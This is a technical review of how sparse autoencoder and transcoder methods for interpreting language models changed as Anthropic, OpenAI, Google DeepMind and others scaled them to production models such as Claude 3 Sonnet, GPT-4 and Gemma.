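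A month later, the case for ghost gradients was weaker. Anthropic had found a bug that treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the results worse. Ghost gradients had also helped one-layer models far more than larger ones. The team said it did not understand well when or why they helped.

The same notes proposed an explanation for the rare latents with matching encoder weights. Some of the language model's neurons are always weakly active. After the autoencoder subtracted the pre-encoder bias, these neurons had nearly constant, nonzero values, so putting weight on them could make a latent less active on every input. If a latent had not learned a useful direction, training only pushed it to become less active, and all such latents did so by putting their weight on these same neurons. On this account, the sparsity penalty had suppressed the rare latents before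 they became useful.

In March, after fixing more bugs and making other changes, Anthropic reported that several of its earlier improvements no longer helped. It also marked its posts on ghost gradients as out of date. The April recipe used neither resampling nor ghost gradients. Anthropic wrote that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and that it had increased the number of latents to "single digit millions without issues".

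The problem returned on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders and counted dead latents in the same way as in April.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest autoencoder had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about 4.3 times as many live ones. Even the middle one had lost a third of its latents, though autoencoders in its size range had caused no trouble in April. The Sonnet runs differed from the earlier ones in both the language model and the number of latents, so either difference could have caused the losses. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce them. For seven months, each solution to dead latents had worked at the scale where the team developed it, then failed or become unnecessary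 at the next.

### The tanh penalty

An L1 penalty also makes active latents too weak, an effect called shrinkage. For a single latent with a decoder column of length 1, a correct activation of a and an actual activation of f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a latent that should have an activation of 1 gets 0.9, which makes the reconstruction worse without turning any latent off.

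In February, Anthropic reported on a different penalty, in which A and B are constants:

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f)$$

The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off. With both constants set to 1, the penalty is about 0.1 for an activation of 0.1, almost the same as under L1. For an activation of 3 it is about 1, and increasing the activation further adds almost nothing. The penalty therefore still pushes weak activations toward zero about as hard as L1 does, but does little to shrink strong ones.

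The tanh penalty was a clear success by the team's usual measures, since autoencoders trained with it recovered more of the MLP layer's contribution for a given number of active latents, often by a wide margin. But the latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to latents that were active far too often, some on more than 10% of tokens. Adjusting both constants and varying the design did not help. A stronger penalty did not eliminate these latents, which suggests that too little pressure on strong activations was not the only problem.

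The team set the tanh penalty aside and kept L1, despite the shrinkage it causes. Had the team relied only on the measurements, it would have adopted tanh and ended up with less interpretable latents. The same problem could affect the rest of the work, because the team chose most of its other changes by whether they lowered a loss.

### The recipe for Claude 3 Sonnet

For Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues moved the autoencoder from an MLP layer to the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so each latent needs fewer weights. The team also expected the middle of the model to hold the most abstract features. Anthropic's January work on an eight-layer model had suggested the same.

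The third reason was cross-layer superposition, where several layers jointly represent one feature. In January, Anthropic had used the term for a more general problem behind a puzzling neuron in a one-layer model. The neuron responded to "it's", to "and/" and to phrases such as "many of", and no other neuron distinguished these cases. The model still predicted the right kind of word after each by combining the neuron with information already in the residual stream. The May paper described the problem in large models, where training puts little pressure on a model to confine a feature to a single layer, so the feature may be spread across several.

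Suppose layers 10 and 11 each write half of a feature into the residual stream. An autoencoder on either MLP layer would find only half of it, but the two halves add up to the whole in the stream after layer 11. If layer 12 also contributes, an autoencoder placed after layer 11 will miss that part. For this reason, Templeton and colleagues regarded the residual stream as only a partial solution. Ideally, they would have used transcoders on the MLP layers, but they found these especially hard to reconcile with features spread over several layers.

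A large autoencoder takes too much compute to train repeatedly with different settings, so the team used scaling laws, which are trends fitted to smaller runs. Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and for any given amount of compute there is a best way to divide it between the two. In the team's experiments, the lowest achievable loss fell steadily as compute increased, and the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Both numbers followed power laws, meaning that multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies the best value by a fixed factor.

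For example, if the best number of latents grew as the compute budget to the power 0.6 and the best number of steps as the budget to the power 0.4, a budget 100 times larger would call for about 16 times as many latents and 6.3 times as many steps. These exponents are invented. Anthropic did not disclose Sonnet's size and left the units off some of its plots. The team used the trends to choose the number of steps for the 34-million-latent run. The best learning rate also fell predictably as the budget grew, so the team had to test only a narrow range for the large runs.

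These trends predict the loss, which is an uncertain guide to interpretability. The team had found that autoencoders with a low loss at λ = 5 tended to have interpretable latents, but had "little confidence" that this was the best measure. The number of active latents (L0) was no more reliable. In April, Anthropic described cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed both parts of the loss by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

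The increase in size also required new engineering. The team split each autoencoder across several chips, built a way to shuffle far larger sets of activations, and extended its displays to handle millions of latents. This work takes up as much of the paper's list of contributions as the changes to the method do.

### From token sets to a language model as grader

In 2023 the team tested its best examples of latents against rules about tokens. One rule identified DNA sequences, which appear in text as strings of the letters A, C, G and T. If each letter is equally likely, a given string of eight has a probability of about 1 in 65,000 in DNA. If the same string has a probability of 1 in 10 billion in ordinary text, it is about 150,000 times as likely in DNA, so the rule classifies it as DNA. The team could then compare the rule's classifications with the latent's activations over millions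 of tokens. Even in this case the rule was cruder than the latent, because it rejected "TGG AGT" for containing a space, while the latent correctly activated.

Many of the latents in Sonnet cannot be defined by a list of tokens. Templeton and colleagues found one that activated on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program, and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages. It also activated on division by zero and on code that added a number to a piece of text, but not on the same misspelling in a set of walking directions. The examples that activated it all contain a programming error, which depends on what the code means.

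The team therefore had Claude 3 Opus rate how well passages that activated a latent matched its description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The team chose four latents that were easy to describe, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and had Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each. Opus rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with the descriptions, and weaker ones as less consistent. The team also used the explain-and-predict test from 2023 to compare 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, and the latents scored significantly higher.

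The token rules could detect when a latent was active without its concept and when it was inactive even though the concept was present. The new method could detect only the first kind of failure, because its grader read only passages where the latent was active. To look for the second, the team would have needed an unbiased collection of texts about each concept, which it had no good way to produce. It made only a basic check, using the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The latent for the bridge was the most active one in every case.

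### Results on Claude 3 Sonnet

In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The 79% from the one-layer model measured how well the language model predicted text, so it is not comparable with the 65%.

Most latents were not copies of individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest autoencoder, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Many latents responded to a concept in several languages, and some responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Latents also continued to split in larger autoencoders. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest autoencoder corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

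To see how much the autoencoders missed, Templeton and colleagues looked for latents matching the boroughs of London. Sonnet could list every borough, but even the largest autoencoder had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it occurred in text. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency per token was about one divided by the number of live latents, or slightly lower. For the largest autoencoder, that was roughly once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents for the same chance. A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

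The team then steered Sonnet with individual latents to test whether they affected its behaviour. They split the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one latent to a chosen value, added the error back and let the model continue. Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the latent for the bridge was set to ten times its normal maximum. Turning up the code error latent made Sonnet invent an error message for a correct program, and setting that latent to a large negative value made it give the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug.

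These experiments are good evidence that the directions affect the model's behavior, but they usually required setting the latent to values outside the range it reached on ordinary text. At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet tended to repeat one token endlessly. Some results also depended on the exact prompt.

The team compared steering by latents with a simpler method, which uses the difference between the model's average activations on a few examples with and without a concept. The simpler method worked about as well in two of seven cases, while only the latent was useful in the other five. But the team had picked these cases because steering by latents had already worked on them, and it noted that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

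Since Sonnet has many layers after the autoencoder, the team could no longer estimate a latent's effect on the output from the weights alone. They instead used attribution, which uses the model's gradients to estimate how much the prediction would change if a latent were switched off. In March, Anthropic had used it on an 18-layer model to find a basketball latent that helped the model complete a sentence about Michael Jordan. On two prompts for Sonnet, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the effect of actually switching latents off. A latent's activation had a correlation of only 0.12 with that effect, so the most active latents were often not the ones that most affected the output.

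Some latents related to deception, flattery, bias and dangerous weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into their existence, because a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie. They thought it more useful to ask when such latents become active, but mostly left this to later work.

### The limits that remained

The team's warning about computation became stronger between the two papers. In 2023 they had said that an autoencoder might take more computation to train than the model it was meant to explain. After the work on Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude too few features, even in the one layer they studied. Finding all the features in every layer with the current method would take much more computation than training the model. They called this untenable and wrote that the field needed far more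 efficient algorithms.

The other main difficulty is that nobody has a direct measure of success, and more computation would not solve this. The loss combines reconstruction and sparsity, but the team did not know the right balance between them or how to recognise it. Shrinkage also remained, and the team believed it did significant harm however large the autoencoder was. The training text contained no conversations between users and an assistant, which are what Sonnet handles in commercial use. The team considered this a superficial limitation that different data could fix.

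### What changed, part by part

Several of the changes did not result directly from Sonnet's size. The team tested its training changes on models of several sizes and preferred changes that lowered the loss consistently, so the new penalty might have improved the one-layer study too. Scale had a clearer role in the use of several chips, the scaling laws, and the new ways of grading latents and estimating their effects. The table combines the May paper with the April notes it relied on. It lists resampling as replaced because the revised training recipe was supposed to keep latents alive without it.

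| Part | One-layer model, 2023 | Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | ReLU encoder, linear decoder | Same | Kept |
| Type of sparsity penalty | L1 | L1 | Kept |
| Test of effects on behaviour | Hold a latent at a chosen value | Same | Kept |
| Number of latents | 512 to 131,072 | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Retuned |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 (April default) | Retuned |
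| Explain-and-predict test | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Opus | Retuned |
| Activations studied | MLP layer | Residual stream at the middle layer | Replaced |
| Control of decoder length | Fixed at 1 | Free, with the length in the penalty | Replaced |
| Centring of the input | Pre-encoder bias | Ordinary encoder bias | Replaced |
| Prevention of dead latents | Resampling | Revised training recipe | Replaced |
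| Choice of training settings | Direct trials | Trends from smaller runs | Replaced |
| Test of a latent's meaning | Rules about tokens | Ratings by Claude 3 Opus | Replaced |
| Estimate of a latent's effect on output | Calculation from the weights | Attribution from gradients | Replaced |
| Rescaling of activations | None | One constant for each dataset | Added |
| Gradual increase of λ | None | Over the first 5% of training | Added |
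| Splitting of the autoencoder across chips | None | Yes | Added |

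## OpenAI's sparse autoencoders, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and the recipes since

OpenAI started from the same recipe as Anthropic, published by Bricken and colleagues, but changed different parts of it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 small and a series of models that share GPT-4's design, up to GPT-4 itself. They trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. Both companies adapted the recipe to production models at about the same time, so comparing their results helps separate the changes that scale required from those the researchers chose to make.

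### TopK in place of the L1 penalty

An L1 penalty can't turn weak latents off without also shrinking the strong ones. Suppose four latents with directions at right angles should have activations of 3, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Turning off the two weak ones requires a λ of 0.8, which also lowers the strong ones to 2.6 and 0.8.

Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013. The autoencoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

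$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

With k = 2, the four latents are 3, 1.2, 0 and 0. The loss is now just the squared reconstruction error, with no λ. Because k sets the number of active latents, the team could compare autoencoders at equal sparsity without first searching for the right λ.

To check for shrinkage, the team kept the same latents active but adjusted their values to minimise the reconstruction error. The adjusted values were higher on average than the originals in autoencoders with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK autoencoders. The adjustment closed only part of the gap in error between the two types, so shrinkage was not the L1 version's only disadvantage.

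TopK's advantage over the L1 version also grew with the number of latents, which is fairly direct evidence that replacing L1 with TopK matters more at scale. There is no such evidence for many of the changes Anthropic made. A drawback is that the autoencoder becomes tuned to the k used in training. Allowing slightly more active latents afterward still improves the reconstruction, but allowing many more makes it much worse.

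### Keeping latents alive

Up to 90% of the latents died in an autoencoder with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small when no remedy was used. Gao and colleagues replaced resampling with two other remedies. One was to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe also used this initialization.

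The second was an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which works as follows:

1. Mark a latent as dead once it has been inactive for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million.
2. Compute the error that remains after the normal reconstruction.
3. Choose the dead latents with the highest values on this input, typically 512 of them, and use them to reconstruct the error.
4. Measure how far they miss it, multiply the squared difference by a small number, typically 1/32, and add the result to the loss.

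AuxK resembles Anthropic's ghost gradients, but it added only about 10% to the computation, while ghost gradients roughly doubled it. In the 16-million-latent autoencoder on GPT-4, 7% of latents were dead. That left about 15 million alive, compared with about 12 million in the 34-million-latent autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet. The 90% and the 7% come from different language models and different numbers of latents, so the gap does not measure the remedies' effect. Tests on GPT-2 small are better evidence that the remedies work, because they added and removed them separately.

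### How the error falls as latents are added

The team measured error on a scale where 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than always predicting the average activation. For autoencoders on GPT-4 that had trained until they stopped improving, they fitted a formula with two variables, the number of latents n and the number active at once k:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

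Only the first term depends on n. For k = 32, the natural logarithm of k is about 3.47, and the formula simplifies to roughly

$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

The 0.20 is a floor that no number of latents can get below. The table gives the formula's values for two settings of k.

| Active latents (k) | Error with 131,072 latents | Error with 16.8 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
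| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With k = 32, using 128 times as many latents reduces the part of the error above the floor from 0.22 to 0.10. Halving it again would take about 70 times as many latents. Larger autoencoders also need more training tokens. On GPT-4, the number needed grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so 128 times as many latents need about 23 times as many tokens and about 3,000 times as much computation.

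The values for 16.8 million latents are extrapolations, because the team lacked the compute to train its largest autoencoder to convergence. The formula also fails when k approaches the number of dimensions in the residual stream, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

The floor surprised the team, since a large enough autoencoder can in principle reconstruct anything. They suspect the floor exists because part of the activation is unstructured noise, but they do not fully understand it. The conference version of the paper, by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), includes another fit, of error against training compute, with a floor of only 0.09, but neither figure is a firm limit.

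Low error is not the goal in itself, because an autoencoder can achieve it without explaining anything. With unlimited latents, it could give every possible activation its own latent and have no error with k = 1.

### Larger language models need more latents

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the language model while keeping k at 32. The smallest model in the series used about a millionth of GPT-4's training compute. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as latents were added.

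That slower fall can matter more than the higher starting point. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of the latents cuts the error by 10% on a small model and 5% on a large one. Cutting the error by a fifth would then take about 4 times as many latents on the small model and about 20 times as many on the large one.

The models shared an architecture and training setup, so differences in design are unlikely to explain the result. The fixed k could explain some of it. If a larger model has more features active on each token, 32 latents will cover a smaller share of them, and a higher k might narrow the gap. The experiment measured only reconstruction error, not whether latents become harder to interpret as models grow.

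### GPT-4 with reconstructed activations

A reconstruction with a small error can still lose information the language model uses. To test for this, the team replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the 16-million-latent autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well GPT-4 then predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

By the older measure, the same autoencoder scores 98.2%. That measure compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by setting the activations to zero:

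$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with reconstruction} - \text{normal loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{normal loss}}$$

As a made-up example, if the loss is 2 normally, 12 with zeros and 2.18 with the reconstruction, the score is 1 − 0.18/10, or 98.2%. Bricken and colleagues had already warned that such percentages make the autoencoder look better than it is. An increase of 0.18 can be a large setback for a language model even though it is small relative to 10, because later improvements in loss are small and take a great deal of compute.

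The 10% figure is easier to interpret, though it also measures average prediction rather than any particular ability. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to study GPT-4 through the autoencoder's latents alone, especially since the autoencoder replaced only one layer.

### Whether the latents had simple meanings

Anthropic rated latents in Claude 3 Sonnet only on texts where the latent was active, which can favour explanations that are too broad. In earlier work at OpenAI, a latent-like unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the explanation "stop" scored highly although it also covers every other use of the word. Gao and colleagues therefore measured both recall (how many of the latent's activations an explanation predicts) and precision (how many of its predictions are correct).

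Measuring precision with a language model took too much compute, so the team used a lighter program that explains a latent by short patterns of tokens, with gaps allowed. On GPT-2 small, explanations of TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of those for L1 latents, with slightly lower precision. When the team ran GPT-2 with latent values predicted from these explanations instead of the real ones, the best result beat a weak baseline, a model that predicts each token from the previous one. Most of what the autoencoder had captured remained unexplained.

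They also checked whether single latents could solve 61 simple classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment. Autoencoders with more latents generally did better.

On GPT-4, the team found latents for complex ideas such as algebraic rings, and some that responded to one concept in several languages. But many latents did not yet have a single clear meaning when sampled across their whole range of activity. The team used passages of only 64 tokens, which it thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. In GPT-2 small, later tokens were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are active by then, so longer passages could well have given worse results.

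### The two laboratories' recipes compared

The table shows what each company did with the 2023 recipe on its way to a production model.

| Part of the 2023 recipe | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer encoder, linear decoder, squared error | Kept | Kept |
| L1 penalty | Kept | Replaced by TopK |
| Decoder columns of length 1 | Replaced by free lengths, counted in the penalty | Kept |
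| Pre-encoder bias | Replaced by an ordinary encoder bias | Kept |
| Resampling of dead latents | Replaced by the revised training recipe | Replaced by AuxK and the transposed start |
| Activations from an MLP layer | Replaced by the residual stream, halfway through | Replaced by the residual stream, five-sixths of the way through |
| Settings chosen by direct trials | Replaced by trends from smaller runs | Replaced by trends from smaller runs |
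| Batch size of 8,192 | Retuned to 2,048 or 4,096 | Retuned to 131,072 |
| No rescaling of activations | Added: one constant for each dataset | Added: each vector centred and scaled to length 1 |
| No splitting across chips | Added | Added: up to 512 parts |

Both companies kept the core of the method, shown in the first row, but encouraged sparsity in different ways. Each succeeded without a part that the other kept, so the L1 penalty, the pre-encoder bias and the fixed column length can't be essential.

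Anthropic dropped the pre-encoder bias and used an ordinary encoder bias. Gao and colleagues kept the pre-encoder bias and found that, on GPT-2 small, removing the ordinary one made no difference to the final error. Either bias is enough by itself. Fixing the length of the decoder columns was also optional with TopK, since there was no longer a sparsity penalty that longer columns could lower, but it slightly reduced the error and the team kept it.

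Both companies replaced resampling, moved to the residual stream and used trends from smaller runs to choose settings. These shared changes are more likely to be necessary at scale. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, may be necessary too. OpenAI did not need it on GPT-2 small, but on GPT-4 training became unstable at higher learning rates without it. Anthropic's April recipe also used clipping.

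Much of OpenAI's remaining effort went into engineering. Few latents are active at once, so most multiplications in the decoder involve zeros, and the team wrote software to skip those multiplications. At the largest sizes, a version that didn't skip them could be ten times slower.

The agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be, because some shared choices may have spread from one team to the other. Gao and colleagues cite Anthropic's April notes and thank several Anthropic researchers for feedback and discussions.

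### Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

TopK was one of several remedies for shrinkage in 2024. In April, before either company's production result, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published another in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). An ordinary encoder uses one number both to determine whether a latent is active and to estimate how strongly. Only the first task needs a sparsity penalty, so the researchers calculated the two separately and applied the L1 penalty only to the first calculation, which they called the gate.

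On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as ordinary ones for a similar reconstruction. Training the Gated ones took up to 50% more computation per step, so the team gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. In a small blind study, human raters found the two types about equally interpretable.

The team shared most of the weights between the two calculations, which made the encoder equivalent to a simpler one with a threshold for each latent. Its activation function, called JumpReLU, outputs zero for values below the threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, values of 3, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3 become 3, 1.2, 0 and 0, as with TopK at k = 2. But on a token with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, JumpReLU keeps all three, while TopK drops the 0.7.

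In July, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained the thresholds directly and penalised L0 itself. L0 changes in jumps, so a tiny change to a threshold usually has no effect on it, and the resulting zero gradient can't guide training. The team instead used an approximate gradient, called a straight-through estimator. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU gave better reconstructions than Gated and TopK autoencoders at equal sparsity. Google DeepMind (2024) used JumpReLU to train and release more than 400 autoencoders, with over 30 million latents in total, for two Gemma models.

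### Anthropic's test of the new designs

By the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues had found their own design, TopK, best overall, and the JumpReLU team had found its own design better than TopK. In August, Anthropic, which had less at stake, published a comparison of six types of autoencoder, including the plain L1 version. It trained each type with about 260,000 latents on a medium-sized, non-frontier model.

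Anthropic did not rely on reconstruction error alone, because the new designs might reach a lower L0 only by optimising it more directly. It also had Claude 3 Haiku take two tests:

- **Sorting:** Haiku saw the texts that most strongly activated each of two latents, then guessed which of the two a new text would activate.
- **Contrast:** Haiku saw two nearly identical sentences, one with a concept such as sarcasm and one without it. A latent was active on only one of them, and Haiku guessed which.

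All the new designs beat the plain L1 version, and they performed similarly to each other. Anthropic thought its tests were too coarse to rank them, and suggested that ease of use and reliability at larger scale might matter more than small differences in score.

One of the successful designs was the tanh penalty, which Anthropic had set aside in February because it produced overactive latents. That problem had now disappeared. Anthropic's best guess was that the April changes to training had fixed it, though it had not tested this. If so, the penalty failed in February because of how it combined with the rest of the old recipe, and a team that tests an idea with only one recipe can discard a good one.

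By January 2025, about eight months after the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, Anthropic had published a recipe without the L1 penalty. It combined JumpReLU with a tanh penalty and reduced dead latents in two ways. It applied a very small penalty to inactive latents, which pushes them towards becoming active, and it set the starting biases so that about 10,000 latents were active on each input. In an autoencoder with a million latents, each would start out active about 1% of the time. The sparsity penalty then increased gradually throughout training. The recipe also covered networks that predict one set of activations from another, as transcoders do.

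### BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders

TopK uses exactly k latents on every token, however much or little there is to describe, a weakness Gao and colleagues had noted themselves. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applied the limit to a whole batch instead. With 4,096 tokens in a batch and k = 32, training keeps the 131,072 largest activations, wherever they occur. Some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one token no longer depends on the others in its batch.

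BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU on the Gemma model, but JumpReLU usually degraded the model's predictions less. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

Sparsity causes a different problem, called feature absorption. Suppose one latent represents punctuation marks and another represents commas. Both should be active on a comma, but the autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by having the comma latent also encode that the comma is a punctuation mark. The punctuation latent then activates on every punctuation mark except commas, so someone relying on it to find punctuation would miss them.

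*Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent this by nesting several autoencoders inside one another. For example, the first 4,096 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 16,384 and the full set. The smallest group has little room for a separate comma latent, so its punctuation latent has to cover commas too. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested the idea on artificial data with known features, where an ordinary autoencoder showed absorption and the nested one avoided it. The paper then tested it on a four-layer model trained on children's stories and on Gemma 2 2B.

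*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews results from a standard set of tests on Gemma 2 2B. The nested Matryoshka design substantially reduced absorption while its reconstructions remained competitive. However, it takes more computation, and two training runs may not find the same features.

### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

More recent autoencoders from companies combine parts of several of these recipes. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used JumpReLU with Matryoshka training for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Their sparsity penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target L0, and a second penalty eliminated latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They initialized the encoder as the decoder's transpose and fixed the column lengths at 1. They also trained with a pre-encoder bias,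 then merged it into the ordinary bias.

For the chat versions of Gemma 3, the team continued training the autoencoders on chats. Templeton and colleagues had expected this kind of fix to work for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Alibaba's Qwen team stayed closer to OpenAI's recipe. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes autoencoders for seven Qwen models. They use TopK with k set to 50 or 100, and an auxiliary loss with OpenAI's weight of 1/32. Almost all finished training with a negligible number of dead latents. But the largest had about 130,000 latents, less than a hundredth of the number in OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder, so they are an easier test of the remedies for dead latents. The widest autoencoders in *Gemma Scope 2* have about a million latents.

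Methods that control the number of active latents more directly have largely replaced the L1 penalty, though there is no single standard in 2026. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 3 and for Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders alongside Google's. The activation function and the penalty changed most after the first production results, and researchers tested most of those changes on models far smaller than GPT-4.

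Further changes of this kind may now bring only small gains. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) introduces a new activation function, and most of its scores on Gemma 2 2B are within a few per cent of JumpReLU's at similar sparsity. McDougall and colleagues, whose team includes the inventors of JumpReLU, wrote in 2025 that they were "less excited" about research into new architectures than about large-scale circuit analysis and practical uses such as debugging strange model behaviour.

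## Transcoders, from GPT-2 to attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Transcoders changed more than sparse autoencoders did when scaled from a small model to a production model. The first transcoders each covered one layer, and researchers used them to trace circuits (sets of connected parts that together produce some behaviour) in GPT-2. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic redesigned the transcoder so that one latent could write to many layers, and developed a longer procedure for tracing how the model reaches an answer.

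### Tracing circuits with fixed weights

In its January 2024 note, Anthropic explained that transcoders were attractive because they let researchers connect latents in different layers by multiplying weights. This works because a transcoder's encoder reads directly from the residual stream and its decoder writes directly back to it, with the only nonlinearity in between. Dunefsky and colleagues turned the idea into a working method five months later. They trained each transcoder to predict the layer's output, minimising the squared error plus an L1 penalty on the latents.

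To see the advantage of transcoders over SAEs, suppose an MLP neuron outputs ReLU(2z − c), where z is the activation of an SAE latent for Polish surnames and c depends on the rest of the text. When z is 1, the neuron outputs 2 in a text where c is 0, and 0 in a text where c is 3. Researchers therefore have to measure the link from the surname latent to anything after the layer again for every text. With transcoders, the dot product that sets the strength of the link between two latents is the same in every text. The nonlinearity remains, but it affects only how active each latent is, which researchers can read off directly.

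When a contribution passes through an attention head, it is also multiplied by the attention weight. If the current token attends to an earlier one with weight 0.3, the earlier latent has activation 2 and the fixed product through the head is 0.5, the contribution is 0.3 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The method takes the attention weight as given and doesn't explain it.

Fixed weights can also suggest what a latent means before anyone looks at text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the starting vector of every token in GPT-2's vocabulary by a latent's encoder pattern. For one latent in the first layer, the highest-scoring tokens were endings of Eastern European surnames, such as "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

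### Tests on small models

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and on two models from Pythia, a series of open research models. The largest, Pythia-1.4B, has 1.4 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as GPT-2 small.

"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" compared the interpretability of 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from the same layer of Pythia-410M. The researchers mixed the latents together and looked for a pattern in the texts that most strongly activated each one, without knowing which type it was. They found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents, a difference that could easily be chance. Sixteen of the 38 SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the 41 transcoder latents.

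They also replaced an MLP layer's output with each method's approximation and measured how much worse the model predicted text. At equal sparsity, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on all three models. This is a good result for transcoders, because they must predict the layer's output, while SAEs receive it as input. But the team chose the learning rate by testing it on transcoders, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs. *DifFRACT* (2026) later made a similar comparison on an image generator, using the same architecture and training setup for both methods. Transcoders were comparable or modestly better in all six of the model parts it tested.

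The more unusual test was a set of nine blind case studies. In each, the researchers picked a random latent in GPT-2 small and tried to work out its meaning from its circuit alone, without reading any text that activated it. This guards against a common risk, since someone who has already seen such text can easily find a circuit that seems to explain it. In one case, the circuit led back to latents for semicolons at the current token, and to latents for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. The researchers guessed that the latent responded to semicolons in academic citations, and its strongest activations did include the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They acknowledged that a few qualitative cases can't replace systematic testing.

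Dunefsky and colleagues then revisited a circuit that other researchers had already studied neuron by neuron. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. They generated all 100 versions of the prompt, with starting years from 1700 to 1799, and examined the MLP layer that the earlier study had found important. The layer's main transcoder latents activated on starting years in a certain range and raised the probability of later years.

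To see how few units could preserve the behaviour, they switched off all but the most variable latents, then did the same with neurons. With fewer than 24 units left on, latents preserved more of the behaviour than neurons did. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply because it raised the probability of all years about equally. A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, but even the full transcoder did not recover all of it.

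### Features that span layers

Cross-layer superposition had discouraged Anthropic from using transcoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, and it also makes circuits hard to read. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that when several layers help represent one feature, a separate transcoder for each layer tends to find its own version of that feature. The circuit then contains a chain of near-copies, and little seems to happen from one to the next.

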